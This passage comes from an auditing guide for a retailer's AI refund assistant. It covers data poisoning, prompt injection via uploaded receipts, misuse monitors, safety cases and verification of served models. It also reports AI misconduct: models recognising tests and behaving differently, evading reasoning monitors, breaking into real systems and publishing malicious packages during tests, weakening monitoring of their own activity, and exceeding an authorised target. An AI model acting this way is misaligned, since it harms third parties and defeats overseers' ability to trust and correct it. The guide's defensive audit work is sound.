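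The retailer can't run either scanner on a model it rents over the internet, but it can ask whether the provider scanned the model and with what tool. It can also limit what a backdoored model could do. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run than to guarantee clean training data. The retailer's gateway performs this check. If a hidden trigger made the model request a $5,000 refund, the gateway would still send the request to a person.

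### Relying on the model provider

Everything the retailer knows about the base model's training comes from the provider or from someone the provider has given access. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for model providers, the auditor obtains independent reports and confirms that they cover the training environments and data pipelines. One common type is the SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Even an entirely favourable report is no evidence about training data if it covers only customer logins and data centres.

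The retailer's auditor should check the report's dates too. A report on a period that ended in March doesn't cover model training that began in April. The auditor should also read any exceptions the outside auditor found, and the list of controls that the report assumes customers operate themselves.

Other useful evidence includes the provider's tests for poisoning, its description of what changed since the previous version, and proof that it signs and checks model files before deployment. The guidelines cover all of these. A provider may have good reason to keep its exact data filters secret, because attackers could use the details. In that case, an independent assessor could examine them in confidence and report the scope, method and result.

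The retailer's contract can require the provider to announce new model versions, disclose any poisoning it discovers, supply annual audit reports and help with investigations. A promise that the training data contains nothing malicious is much less useful as evidence, because the provider may not know whether it is true. Finding 250 bad documents among millions would be as hard for the provider as for anyone else.

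The Cloud Security Alliance suggests reproducible pipelines that link each model to the code that produced it, with automated security checks before release. A provider could go further by recording hashes of the training data, the code and each version of the model saved during training. An independent party could later rerun parts of the training and compare the results, which would make it much harder to substitute different data or a different model without detection.

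This would still not prove that the model was clean. Rerunning the training may not give exactly the same weights, so the comparison has to allow small differences, which might include a backdoor. Any poisoned documents the provider had collected in good faith would also be in the record, with valid hashes. The record would be most useful after someone identified a poisoned document, because the provider could then work out which models were trained on it and warn their users.

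Few retailers could demand such records today. If the provider offers only a general security certificate, the auditor should mark the base model's training data "not tested" and list the evidence requested and refused.

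## Testing controls against deliberate misuse by users

In the earlier example of misuse, the attacker is the customer, who had the refund assistant write fraudulent refund notices to send to strangers. In a prompt injection, the customer may be the victim, for instance if somebody else hid instructions in a receipt that the customer uploaded in good faith.

A retailer's assistant might write a fraudulent notice because a customer asked for one, or because hidden text in an uploaded receipt told it to. Suspending the account stops a fraudster, but in the second case it may punish an innocent customer. To test whether the retailer's staff can tell the two cases apart, the auditor has one test customer ask for a fraudulent notice outright and another upload a receipt whose hidden text makes the assistant write one. Reviewers should be able to see from the records where the instruction came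 from. They will probably also need the account's history, because the customer could have added the hidden text.

A monitor, a second system that reads conversations and flags harmful ones, can also handle one threat well and the other badly. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on simulated conversations, including some where the user had spread a harmful task over several messages and others where a tool result carried an injection. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the spread-out tasks and 0.99 on the injections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on the injections. The retailer therefore needs separate results for misuse, even if its monitor did well in the injection tests.

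### A test for each control

| Control | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use policy | Two reviewers separately apply the policy to the same 40 requests | They often disagree, or the policy omits a harm the retailer has already identified |
| Identity checks | Suspend a test customer and time how long the same person needs to get a working account | It takes less time than the retailer assumed |
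| Rate limits | Send harmless messages above the limit through every channel | The assistant answers the extra messages, or no log entry records the breach |
| Refusals | Send forbidden requests and similar legitimate ones, many times each | The assistant answers too many of the first or refuses too many of the second |
| Input and output monitoring | Run abusive and harmless test sessions | The monitor misses too many of the first or flags too many of the second |
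| Human review | Mix test alerts with real ones | Reviewers misjudge too many, or reach them too late |
| Suspension | Suspend a test account during an open session | Any channel still answers |

Much of the assistant's refusal behaviour comes from the model provider's training. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that the safeguards of every system it tested could be bypassed, and that protection varied between companies. The auditor should therefore test refusals on the retailer's own assistant.

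Rate limits help most against abuse that takes many attempts. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions. At one interaction a minute, the attack would take about 167 hours, which leaves time for someone to detect it. But a fraudster who needs only one convincing notice can get it in a single reply, which no practical rate limit would prevent.

### What LOG-15 and LOG-16 require

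The AI Controls Matrix requires logging and monitoring the content and metadata of both inputs (LOG-15) and outputs (LOG-16). The auditor needs both records to see what a customer asked for and whether the customer got it.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps, input logs should cover every route into the application and identify the user, session and time. Output logs should include the model version, and the auditor should be able to trace outputs that a filter or a person rejected or changed. If the retailer logged only the replies that customers saw, the auditor couldn't tell how often the output filter had stopped a fraudulent notice.

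One step could let an inadequate log pass. The auditor checks whether the input log captures the "input payload structure", which a company could satisfy by recording only each message's format and length. The control requires the content, which a reviewer needs to recognise a fraudulent notice.

All the steps under both controls are interviews or inspections of records, so the auditor should add a test that sends messages and checks that they were logged. For example, the auditor could send 50 messages, each containing a unique code, through the web chat, the email channel and attachments. Every code should appear in the input log, and a shared session number should link it to the reply in the output log. A missing message is a software fault. This test does not show whether anyone could alter the log later.

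The monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. LOG-14 requires immediate notification when the monitoring system fails. The auditor tests this by switching off the monitor in a test copy and recording who receives a warning and when.

### Following one case from message to suspension

A seeded case is one the auditor plants to see how the organisation handles it. As in the test of refund approvals, the manager knows the plan but the reviewers don't. A test customer asks for a refund notice addressed to a stranger. The notice stays in the test account, and the auditor records the time of each stage.

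| Stage | Where the auditor finds the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes the notice | Test customer's chat | Monday, 09:00 |
| The application logs the request and the reply | Input and output logs | Monday, 09:00 |
| The monitor raises an alert | Alert queue | Monday, 09:06 |
| A reviewer opens the alert | Case record | Tuesday, 14:10 |
| The reviewer suspends the account | Account system | Tuesday, 14:30 |
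| The assistant refuses the next message | Test customer's chat | Tuesday, 14:31 |

Suspension took 29.5 hours, and the alert spent 29 of them waiting for a reviewer, so a faster monitor would make almost no difference. Before the suspension, the account could have obtained up to 590 more replies under a limit of 20 messages an hour, but no more than 40 under a limit of 20 a day. The retailer can therefore partly make up for slow review with a strict rate limit.

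LOG-05 requires "timely" action on suspicious activity but sets no deadline. Pramod and colleagues offer a useful way to set one. They count a flag as timely only if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task. An earlier flag interrupts a conversation in which nothing harmful has happened yet, and a later one comes too late to stop the task. When the user spread the task over several messages, all their monitors did poorly on this measure, even those that could usually distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones.

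By this standard, the alert at 09:06 came too late to stop the first notice, though it could still prevent later ones. The auditor should report both the share of forbidden replies that the application blocked before the customer saw them and the time from the first forbidden reply to suspension.

### The detector passes and the control fails

An auditor can find delays by following a single case, but needs many cases to estimate how much abuse the retailer catches. Suppose the auditor runs 200 seeded abusive sessions and the monitor flags 170. The detection rate is 85%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 79% to 89% if the sessions are independent. The retailer had required the monitor to flag at least 75%, so the monitor passes.

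In live use, the assistant handles 100,000 chat sessions a day, most of them simple order lookups that never become tickets. Suppose 100 of these sessions are abusive and the monitor flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- true alerts: 85% of 100 = 85
- false alerts: 1% of 99,900 = 999
- all alerts: 1,084

Fewer than 8% of the alerts concern real abuse. If staff can review 200 alerts a day and choose them at random, they see 18% of the alerts and about 16 of the 100 abusive sessions. The monitor misses another 15, and the remaining 69 are flagged but staff don't have time to review them.

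The retailer had also required staff to act on at least half of all abusive sessions within a day. Staff reach only 16% of those sessions, so the control as a whole fails even if reviewers correctly judge every case they open.

The auditor could measure this directly by spreading the 200 seeded sessions over 20 working days and following each one to the end. About 31 would reach a reviewer. Running them all in one day would add 170 alerts to the queue and make the reviewers' workload unrealistic.

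Published results for monitors can hide this problem. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in practice but common in a benchmark. They therefore fix the share of harmless conversations that a monitor may flag, but at just under 10%. At 10%, the retailer would get almost 10,000 false alerts a day.

The table shows what some changes would achieve if everything else stayed the same.

| Change | Abusive sessions reached, out of 100 |
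|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Halve the false alerts | 29 |
| Double the reviewers' capacity to 400 a day | 31 |
| Add a second check that drops 85% of false alerts and 10% of true ones | 68 |
| Review every alert | 85 |

The second check could be a language model that sorts alerts before a person sees them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a similar arrangement in which models handle easy cases quickly and help people with the hard ones. The figures for the second check are assumptions, so the auditor would have to measure them with seeded sessions too. The second check would also discard eight or nine true alerts a day before any reviewer saw them.

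The result also depends on whether the retailer counts sessions or accounts. If the 100 abusive sessions came from ten accounts with ten sessions each, and the chances are independent, staff would have an 82% chance of seeing at least one session from any given account. They could then suspend about eight of the ten accounts within the day. If every session came from a new account, they would reach only 16 of the 100. The auditor should check how the sessions are spread across accounts before accepting either figure.

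The retailer can't know in advance that 100 sessions a day are abusive, but it can estimate the number by reviewing randomly chosen alerts. If 16 of 200 are genuine, about 87 of all 1,084 alerts are likely to be genuine. Dividing 87 by the 85% detection rate gives an estimate of 102 abusive sessions. If the retailer starts reviewing the most suspicious alerts first, it should still review some at random so it can keep making this estimate.

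The 85% depends on which sessions were seeded. Suppose the purpose was obvious from the first message in 120 of them, and the monitor flagged 116 (97%). In the other 80, the purpose became clear only gradually, and the monitor flagged 54 (68%). If most real abuse is gradual, the true detection rate could be below the required 75%. The auditor should report the two rates separately and base the mix of sessions on past cases, if there are any.

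Reading unflagged sessions is a poor substitute for seeding. The 15 missed sessions are among nearly 99,000 that the monitor didn't flag, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 14% chance of including at least one.

### Honest customers and their data

The 999 false alerts all come from honest customers' sessions, so if the retailer automatically suspended the account behind every alert, it would suspend about 12 honest customers for each abuser. A less drastic response would be to slow the session down or turn off the refund function until a person has reviewed the session. OWASP AI Exchange lists both kinds of response and recommends choosing between them based on how certain the detection is and how much harm is likely.

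Refusals can create a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry group of large AI developers, warns that fixing weaknesses in a model's refusals can make it decline legitimate requests, such as medical questions. For the retailer, some of the worst mistakes would affect fraud victims. A person who receives a suspicious refund notice may well paste it into the chat to ask whether it is real, and a monitor trained to recognise fraudulent notices could flag that person as the fraudster.

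The auditor should therefore pair each type of forbidden request with legitimate requests that resemble it. These should include questions from victims and customers' requests for copies of their own refund notices. The retailer should set a limit for wrongful refusals before the test, as it did for wrongly blocked tickets. It should also check how long wrongly suspended customers wait to get their accounts back.

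Monitoring also creates a privacy risk, because customers type addresses, card numbers and sometimes details of an illness. LOG-15 calls for logging the content of every input, yet under one of its audit steps, logs should not capture sensitive personal data unless the AI function requires it and the company protects it properly. LOG-08 covers removing such data from logs or replacing it with tokens. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the same conflict. Logs help developers find patterns that real-time detection misses, but users may not want a company to keep their conversations or let its staff read them.

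A retailer could keep basic records of every session and the full text of flagged sessions only, with names and card numbers masked. This protects customers, but the retailer could no longer check the text of unflagged sessions for abuse that the monitor missed. This approach also wouldn't satisfy the wording of LOG-15, so the auditor should report the difference and the retailer's legal reasons for it.

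The auditor can test the masking by having a test customer type a fake card number and then searching for it in the logs, the alert queue and the reviewers' screen. The reviewers should also judge the seeded sessions with the masking on, because if it hides the recipient's name, they may not be able to tell that a refund notice was meant for a stranger. If the retailer deletes text after seven days but alerts wait nine days for review, the reviewers will have nothing to read.

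When company policy bars an auditor from reading customers' logs, the guidance for LOG-08 suggests using logs from a test environment instead. These can show whether masking works, but not how customers use the assistant.

### From test results to a claim about risk

The auditor now has a detection rate, a review rate and several delays, but the retailer wants to know how much harm to expect. Two publications from 2025 deal with estimating harm from such measurements, both mainly for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

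In February 2025 the UK institute published a five-step process, which the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises. All five steps suit an ordinary application with little change:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. "Customers may not impersonate us" becomes "the controls must prevent a signed-in customer from obtaining a refund notice addressed to someone else".
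2. List the safeguards. The institute distinguishes those that act within the system, those that control who has access, and those that keep the others effective over time. The retailer's refusals, account checks and monitor updates are examples of each.
3. Gather evidence, such as attack tests and results on fixed sets of requests, with outsiders either collecting or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will find new ways to misuse the system.
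5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

The fifth step is the hardest because it requires an argument connecting the test results to the requirement. A safety case is such an argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

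DeepMind distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a harm from arguments that safeguards prevent the harm. The retailer can't argue that its assistant is unable to write a fraudulent notice, because any good language model can write one. But if the assistant has no function for emailing strangers, the retailer can argue that the assistant is unable to deliver the notice, and the auditor can check this by inspecting its tools.

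*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for an imaginary developer. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers then try to get useful answers from the protected model, and the developer records how many requests each tester fulfils and how long it takes. These records measure effort, which is a better guide than a success rate to whether people will give up.

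Account bans would keep interrupting these testers, so the developer measures bans separately. The testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them whenever it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how much delay a ban actually causes.

Suppose a tester of the refund assistant obtains six usable notices in two hours and would have lost the account three times. If getting a new account takes four hours, the six notices take 14 hours, or two hours and 20 minutes each. If it takes five minutes, each notice takes about 23 minutes. A fraudster who needs 30 minutes to write a notice unaided would save time only in the second case. The identity check may therefore matter more than a few extra points on the monitor's detection rate.

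Clymer and colleagues turn effort into risk with what they call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates this with and without the protected assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce this risk by making each request take longer, so that more people give up before they succeed.

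The retailer can use this reasoning, but parts of the model don't fit. In the model, the assistant affects risk only by saving time, whereas the refund assistant might also make a notice more convincing by using the retailer's real wording. The model also covers harms that take an attacker at least two weeks of work. Clymer and colleagues give the developer a month to repair failing safeguards, and in their example simulation the risk takes three months to cross the limit after the safeguards collapse. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. A refund notice takes one request, so the retailer needs a repair deadline of minutes or hours.

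The model's accuracy also depends on its inputs, many of which are expert guesses. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Estimates are easier to check for an ordinary application, because the retailer can compare its estimate with the number of fraudulent notices victims report, though many victims won't report them.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compared the help that models gave with romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft against what a web search provides, and found that the models gave minimal practical assistance. The AI Security Institute adds that "uncensored" models with downloadable weights gave noticeably more help than models with safety training, and that the tests covered only text. Developers have since released stronger models, for which the finding may not hold.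 The comparison with a web search is still worth copying in the retailer's tests, because a control that blocks only information anyone can quickly find online prevents little harm.

The structure of a safety case carries over better than its numbers. For the retailer, the main claim might be that misuse of the assistant causes no more than an agreed monthly loss. It would rest on several smaller claims:

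- The seeded sessions resemble real abuse. The evidence is past cases and the judgement of the fraud team.
- The monitor flags at least 75% of abusive sessions. The evidence is the 170 out of 200.
- Staff act on at least half of abusive sessions within a day. The evidence is a review rate of about 16%, so this claim is false.
- The abuse that remains costs less than the agreed loss. The evidence is the retailer's fraud records.
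- The controls stay in place. The evidence is the change records.

The argument fails at the third claim, however good the monitor is, and a report on the monitor alone would have left that claim out. Outside reviewers found similar omissions in a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises the safety case for its vague main claim and its inadequate description of the setting in which people would use and oversee the system. For the refund assistant, that setting includes a review team that can read 200 alerts a day.

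## Whether test results hold in production and over time

The refund assistant could pass every test in October and still pay wrongful refunds in November. The auditor may have tested a copy that differs from the assistant customers use, or somebody may have changed the live assistant since the test.

### Matching the test copy to the live assistant

Auditors run most attacks on a copy of the assistant to keep hundreds of malicious tickets out of the real payment system. The copy has to match the live assistant in everything that could change a result.

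| What must match | A mismatch that would mislead | Record that shows the match |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The copy runs a newer, more resistant version | The exact version in the settings and in the output log |
| System instructions | Staff added a sentence to the live text in September | A hash of the full text that each one sends |
| Tools and permissions | The copy lacks the forgotten store-credit function | The tool list sent with each request, and the permissions of each login |
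| Filters | The copy's filter is more sensitive or covers more channels | Filter version, sensitivity, channels and timeout setting |
| Documents and memory | The copy searches only freshly approved articles | Hashes of the articles in each index |
| Model settings | The copy uses less randomness | The settings logged with each request |

The retailer can put all these details in one file and add the file's hash to every log entry. If entries from the test and from live customers have the same hash, the details in the file were the same for both. Matching hashes don't rule out changes that the file doesn't record, such as a change the model provider makes on its own computers.

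Filters need particular care because the same model can give opposite results with different safeguards, and a report that names only the model doesn't show which safeguards were tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of biological misuse on several variants of one OpenAI model. In one test, an early variant without the outer layer of classifiers rarely refused the requests, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

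More than one version of the application may also be live at once. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps for CCC-02, the auditor checks that a company releases AI changes gradually, for example to a few customers first. Gradual release is good practice, but if 10% of customers have new system instructions, a test from one account covers only one of the two versions. The auditor should use the logs to find every version that served customers, then test each one or state which ones the results cover.

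### Models that recognise a test

Even tests on an exact copy of the production system can mislead if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently when it does. It could recognise a test from an order number such as TEST-001, a customer with no history, or 20 nearly identical complaints about a kettle.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from the earlier GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. A model can notice a test and still act as it would have anyway, so that figure isn't the share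 of results that were wrong.

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave either better or worse. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four cybersecurity tests in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems. When Anthropic later simulated one of these incidents, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the simulation's results to the real world.

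A model's statements about its situation are also weak evidence of what drives its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The refund assistant's auditor should therefore measure behaviour by running the same attacks with and without obvious signs of a test. Suppose 3 of 400 attacks succeed when the orders look artificial and 12 of 400 succeed when they look real. If the trials are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. Only the second result exceeds the retailer's 2% limit, so the auditor should rely on that one.

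Realistic tests need inputs that resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour from a simulation based on internal traffic in Codex, the company's coding agent. The retailer could similarly build test tickets from old ones, replacing personal data and attaching plausible order histories. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but can't prove that it noticed none.

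Controls that don't depend on the model's behaviour avoid this problem. The gateway holds a $51 refund for approval whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. The same is true of limits on order lookups, the approval step for help articles, rate limits and account suspension. The settings tested must still match those in production.

### What should trigger a retest

A fixed schedule is a poor guide to when a test result stops being valid. Even with AIUC-1's quarterly tests, a change could go unexamined for almost three months. Control A&A-03 in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix also requires independent assessments in response to significant changes or emerging risks, but lets the organisation decide what is significant. The retailer should list the changes it considers significant before the year begins.

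| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Model version, model settings or system instructions | Injection, refusals and harmless tickets |
| New tool or wider permission | Direct requests to the gateway, and attacks aimed at that tool |
| Filter version, sensitivity or coverage | Attacks and harmless tickets, with the filter on and off |
| New document source or import route | Planted articles and indirect injection |
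| Gateway rule | Requests just inside and just outside the rule |
| New kind of attack, or an incident elsewhere | That attack, adapted to this assistant |
| Higher refund limit or more malicious tickets | The pass mark first, then any test that no longer meets it |

The last row is easy to miss because the tolerable rate can fall even if the software hasn't changed at all.

Model updates can change test results a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The old model's result would have been a very poor predictor of the new model's behaviour, and the next update could make results worse.

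For a small change, the retailer can first rerun its static attack set and its harmless tickets, and stop the release if the results get worse. After a model update, the auditor also needs to run a new adaptive search, because attacks refined against the old model have not been adapted to the new one.

### Tracing a year's changes to their tests

The auditor next checks whether the retailer followed its list, starting with the changes that reached customers. Change tickets omit any change that nobody recorded, so the auditor gets a more complete population of changes from deployment logs, the history of feature switches and the model versions in the output log.

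Suppose these records show 94 changes during the year, but only 86 have change tickets. The other eight need an explanation before any sampling. The auditor then divides the 94 changes by risk, examining all 14 that affected the model, tools, permissions or gateway rules, and a random sample of 25 from the remaining 80, which include small edits to the instructions.

For each selected change, the auditor looks for a test record and asks:

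- Does it have the same configuration hash as the version released?
- Did the test finish before the release?
- Did the result meet the pass mark, or did a named person accept the exception?
- Did somebody other than the person who made the change approve it?

If all 25 sampled changes have proper test records, as many as seven of the 80 could still lack one, at the usual 95% confidence. That may be tolerable for small edits but not for changes to the refund limit, so the 14 should all be checked rather than sampled. If both sets of records included configuration hashes, a program could match all 94 changes.

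Control CCC-07 requires the company to detect changes from its approved baseline and notify someone. The Cloud Security Alliance's suggested tests cover poor answers and confused users, but none changes the configuration. The auditor should therefore add a test that does, such as raising the refund limit in the test copy without approval and measuring how long the alert takes.

### A model update halfway through the year

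Suppose the audit covers January to December, the retailer moved to a new model on 1 July, and the auditor tests the assistant in October. The results are direct evidence about the new model only. They can support a conclusion about July to December if the change records show no other relevant change during those six months.

For January to June, the best evidence is a test of the old model, if the provider still offers it. The auditor restores the old instructions, tools and filter settings from version control and repeats the attacks. If the provider has retired the model, the auditor must rely on tests the retailer ran at the time. These are more useful if the retailer kept every attack, reply and gateway decision, because the auditor can then recount the successful attacks. If no adequate test exists, the auditor should mark those months "not tested".

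The two halves need separate results. Suppose ten of 400 attacks succeeded against the old model and none of 600 against the new one. The old model's observed rate is 2.5%, which is above the retailer's limit, but the combined rate is 1%, with an upper bound of 1.7%, so the assistant would appear to pass.

The date of the retailer's own test matters too. If it updated the model on 1 July but didn't test the new version until 20 August, customers used an untested assistant for seven weeks. A good result in August suggests the retailer was probably lucky during those weeks, but the control that requires testing before release still failed.

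### Checking which model an API serves

All of this assumes that the version number the provider reports in the log is correct. Companies that host other developers' models may have a financial reason to serve a cheaper model instead. They may also serve a more compressed copy of the right model or run it with slightly different software.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, propose a way to check from outside. The main part of the test has five steps:

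1. The auditor writes 12 prompts, each asking the model to choose one digit from two to four options, and fixes them before testing.
2. The auditor sends each prompt once to a trusted reference, such as the model developer's own API, and records the probability of each digit.
3. The auditor sends each prompt 50 times to the API under test, with the same settings and a limit of one token, and counts the answers. Anything other than the listed digits counts as "other".
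4. A program measures how far the answers differ from the reference probabilities.
5. The program simulates how much difference chance alone would produce, and subtracts it.

The measure in the fourth step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of answers that gave option i, and pᵢ is its probability on the reference. If the reference gives 1 with 70% probability and 2 with 30%, but the API under test gives each answer 25 times, D is 0.087. D is zero when the distributions are identical. Wu and colleagues adjust this formula for small samples and average the result over the 12 prompts.

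One study tested seven routes to the same DeepSeek model. The developer's own API, compared with itself, scored almost exactly zero. The six other hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, far more than chance would explain. Testing one host took 600 requests and cost about a third of a cent.

A high score shows that something differs, but not what differs, why, or whether customers would notice. The host with the highest score completed 45 of 89 tasks on a benchmark of computer work, close to the developer's 48, and another host completed 53. An auditor who finds a difference should ask the host about it and repeat the attack tests through that host, since the original results may not apply.

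An average can also hide a host that occasionally serves a different model. So in a second test, Wu and colleagues collected 20 longer texts from each host and used the reference to measure how surprising each token was. DigitalOcean had a low average score in the first test but the most extreme results in the second, and it completed only 33 of the 89 tasks. However, 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, so a different model may not be the cause.

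The method assumes that the reference is authentic and reveals its probabilities, and that its operator is not colluding with the host. Both APIs must use the same settings and behave consistently during the test. Repeated requests must also be independent, so a cache that returned the first answer 50 times would invalidate the count.

The weakest assumption is that the host can't recognise the test. A dishonest host could send requests for random digits to the real model and customers' messages to a cheaper one. New prompts prevent the host from preparing answers, but not from recognising the type of question. The auditor could make the test harder to recognise by using short questions that resemble the assistant's normal work, such as whether a ticket asks for a refund, and sending them from the retailer's ordinary account.

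The retailer rents its model directly from the developer, so it has no independent reference. It can still check for change by saving the model's answers to fixed prompts on the day of the audit and comparing them with new answers each month. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier method by Gao and colleagues that compares two samples of answers, using 200 to 250 requests to the API under test and the same number to the reference. Applying this method to the retailer's old and new answers could reveal an unannounced update, but not whether the model was the advertised one to begin with.

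### Proof from the provider

Stronger evidence requires the provider's help. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which keeps the model secret but prevents the provider from swapping it later. For each answer, the provider also commits to the scores the model gave to possible next tokens.

The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and waits until it has the answers before asking the provider to prove how far its recorded scores were from those of the committed model. Small differences are normal because computers round numbers differently, but large ones suggest that the provider used a different model or lower numerical precision than advertised.

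Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but a random selection is enough to catch a provider that cheats often. If the provider alters a share α of requests, and a check catches an altered one with probability d, the number of checks for a 95% chance of at least one detection is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − αd)

If the provider alters 10% of requests (α) and each check of an altered request has a 1% chance of detecting the change (d), the auditor needs about 3,000 checks (n). If the provider alters only 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000. Guo and colleagues detected a swapped model in over 40% of individual checks, which would reduce n to about 74 with α at 10%. They detected lower precision in only 1.3% to 10.3% of checks.

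The recording slowed the provider's service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which is practical only because proofs are rare.

| Approach | What the provider must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ventor-QTest | Nothing beyond answering requests | The host may recognise the test |
| IMMACULATE | Commit to a model, record scores and supply proofs | It can miss occasional changes |
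| Trusted graphics chips | Run the model on special hardware, about 20% slower | Only certain chips support it |
| Cryptographic proof of every answer | Prove the whole computation | Far too slow for a commercial service |

Guo and colleagues present their scheme as needing no trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor. An auditor would therefore still have to trust that hardware for the checks.

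A single retailer is unlikely to persuade a large provider to install such a system. If a provider did offer one, each legitimate update would need a new commitment, so its customers would reliably know when to retest. But even a perfect proof would identify only the model, not the retailer's instructions, filter or gateway.

### Logs that the assistant can't alter

Much of this evidence comes from logs, so the auditor has to know whether anything is missing from them. The Cloud Security Alliance's steps for LOG-09 include looking for missing entries. A good way to find them is to compare records from different systems. Suppose the model provider billed the retailer for 1,204,000 requests in June, but the input log contains 1,198,500. The other 5,500 might be automatic retries or come from a job that nobody logs. The auditor can also compare refunds in the payment ledger with decisions in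 the gateway's log.

The assistant itself could tamper with the logs. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own activity. Under the audit steps for LOG-02, neither users nor parts of the application should be able to tamper with audit logs. Where feasible, the logs should be append-only, which means software can add entries but can't change or delete old ones.

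The auditor tests this in the copy by using the assistant's own login to try to edit a log entry, delete one, turn off logging, shorten how long logs are kept and lower the monitor's sensitivity. Every attempt should fail and raise an alert. The auditor repeats the attempts with the login of an engineer who maintains the assistant, because a log is much less useful if the person who caused a problem can erase the record of it.

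Some systems also store a hash of the previous entry in each log entry, so that changing an entry later breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain, so the latest hash should be stored elsewhere. The auditor can't use the chain to detect events that the application never recorded, so the comparison with the provider's bill is still necessary.

Even a complete log can mislead its reader. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the company's incidents. The monitors would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The retailer's monitor should therefore judge refunds by the gateway's record, regardless of how the assistant explains them.

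### Before a test that uses live tools

Tests can do real damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which an open internet connection went unnoticed because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other. In one test, the made-up target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude couldn't reach the intended target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

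Those were hacking exercises for models without their usual safeguards, and a refund assistant is much less dangerous. But its test copy may share a payment login with the live system, and the automated attacker that the auditor runs against it is itself an agent with instructions to cause harm. Most of the practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) apply to the retailer with small changes:

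- **Test the isolation before every run.** From each machine and tool in the copy, the auditor tries to reach an outside address that the auditor owns. Only the connection to the model's API should work.
- **Keep real credentials out.** The API key belongs outside the test environment, and the payment login should work only in the payment company's test mode. A one-cent refund should appear in the test ledger and nowhere else.
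- **Use names that can't be real.** Internet standards reserve domains such as example.com, so a message to an address there won't reach a stranger.
- **Check that the task is possible.** If the test order system is offline, an agent may look for another way to finish its task.
- **State limits as instructions.** "Do not contact any other system" still applies if the isolation fails, whereas "you have no internet access" becomes false and may convince the model that real systems are part of the test.
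- **Watch the run and be able to stop it.** A monitor that knows the limits should end the run and alert a named person when an agent crosses one.

The advice about instructions conflicts with the need to match production. If the auditor adds test limits to the refund assistant's system instructions, the assistant is no longer the one customers use, and the model has been told it is in a test. The auditor should give the written limits to the automated attacker instead. The network, the test logins and the monitor have to enforce the assistant's limits from outside.

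Some tests have to use the live system, such as mixing wrongful refunds with real ones to test the approvers. The auditor should get written permission from the retailer and check whether the model provider's or payment company's terms forbid attacks. The tests should use only accounts the auditor controls, with a cap on total refunds and a person ready to reverse them.

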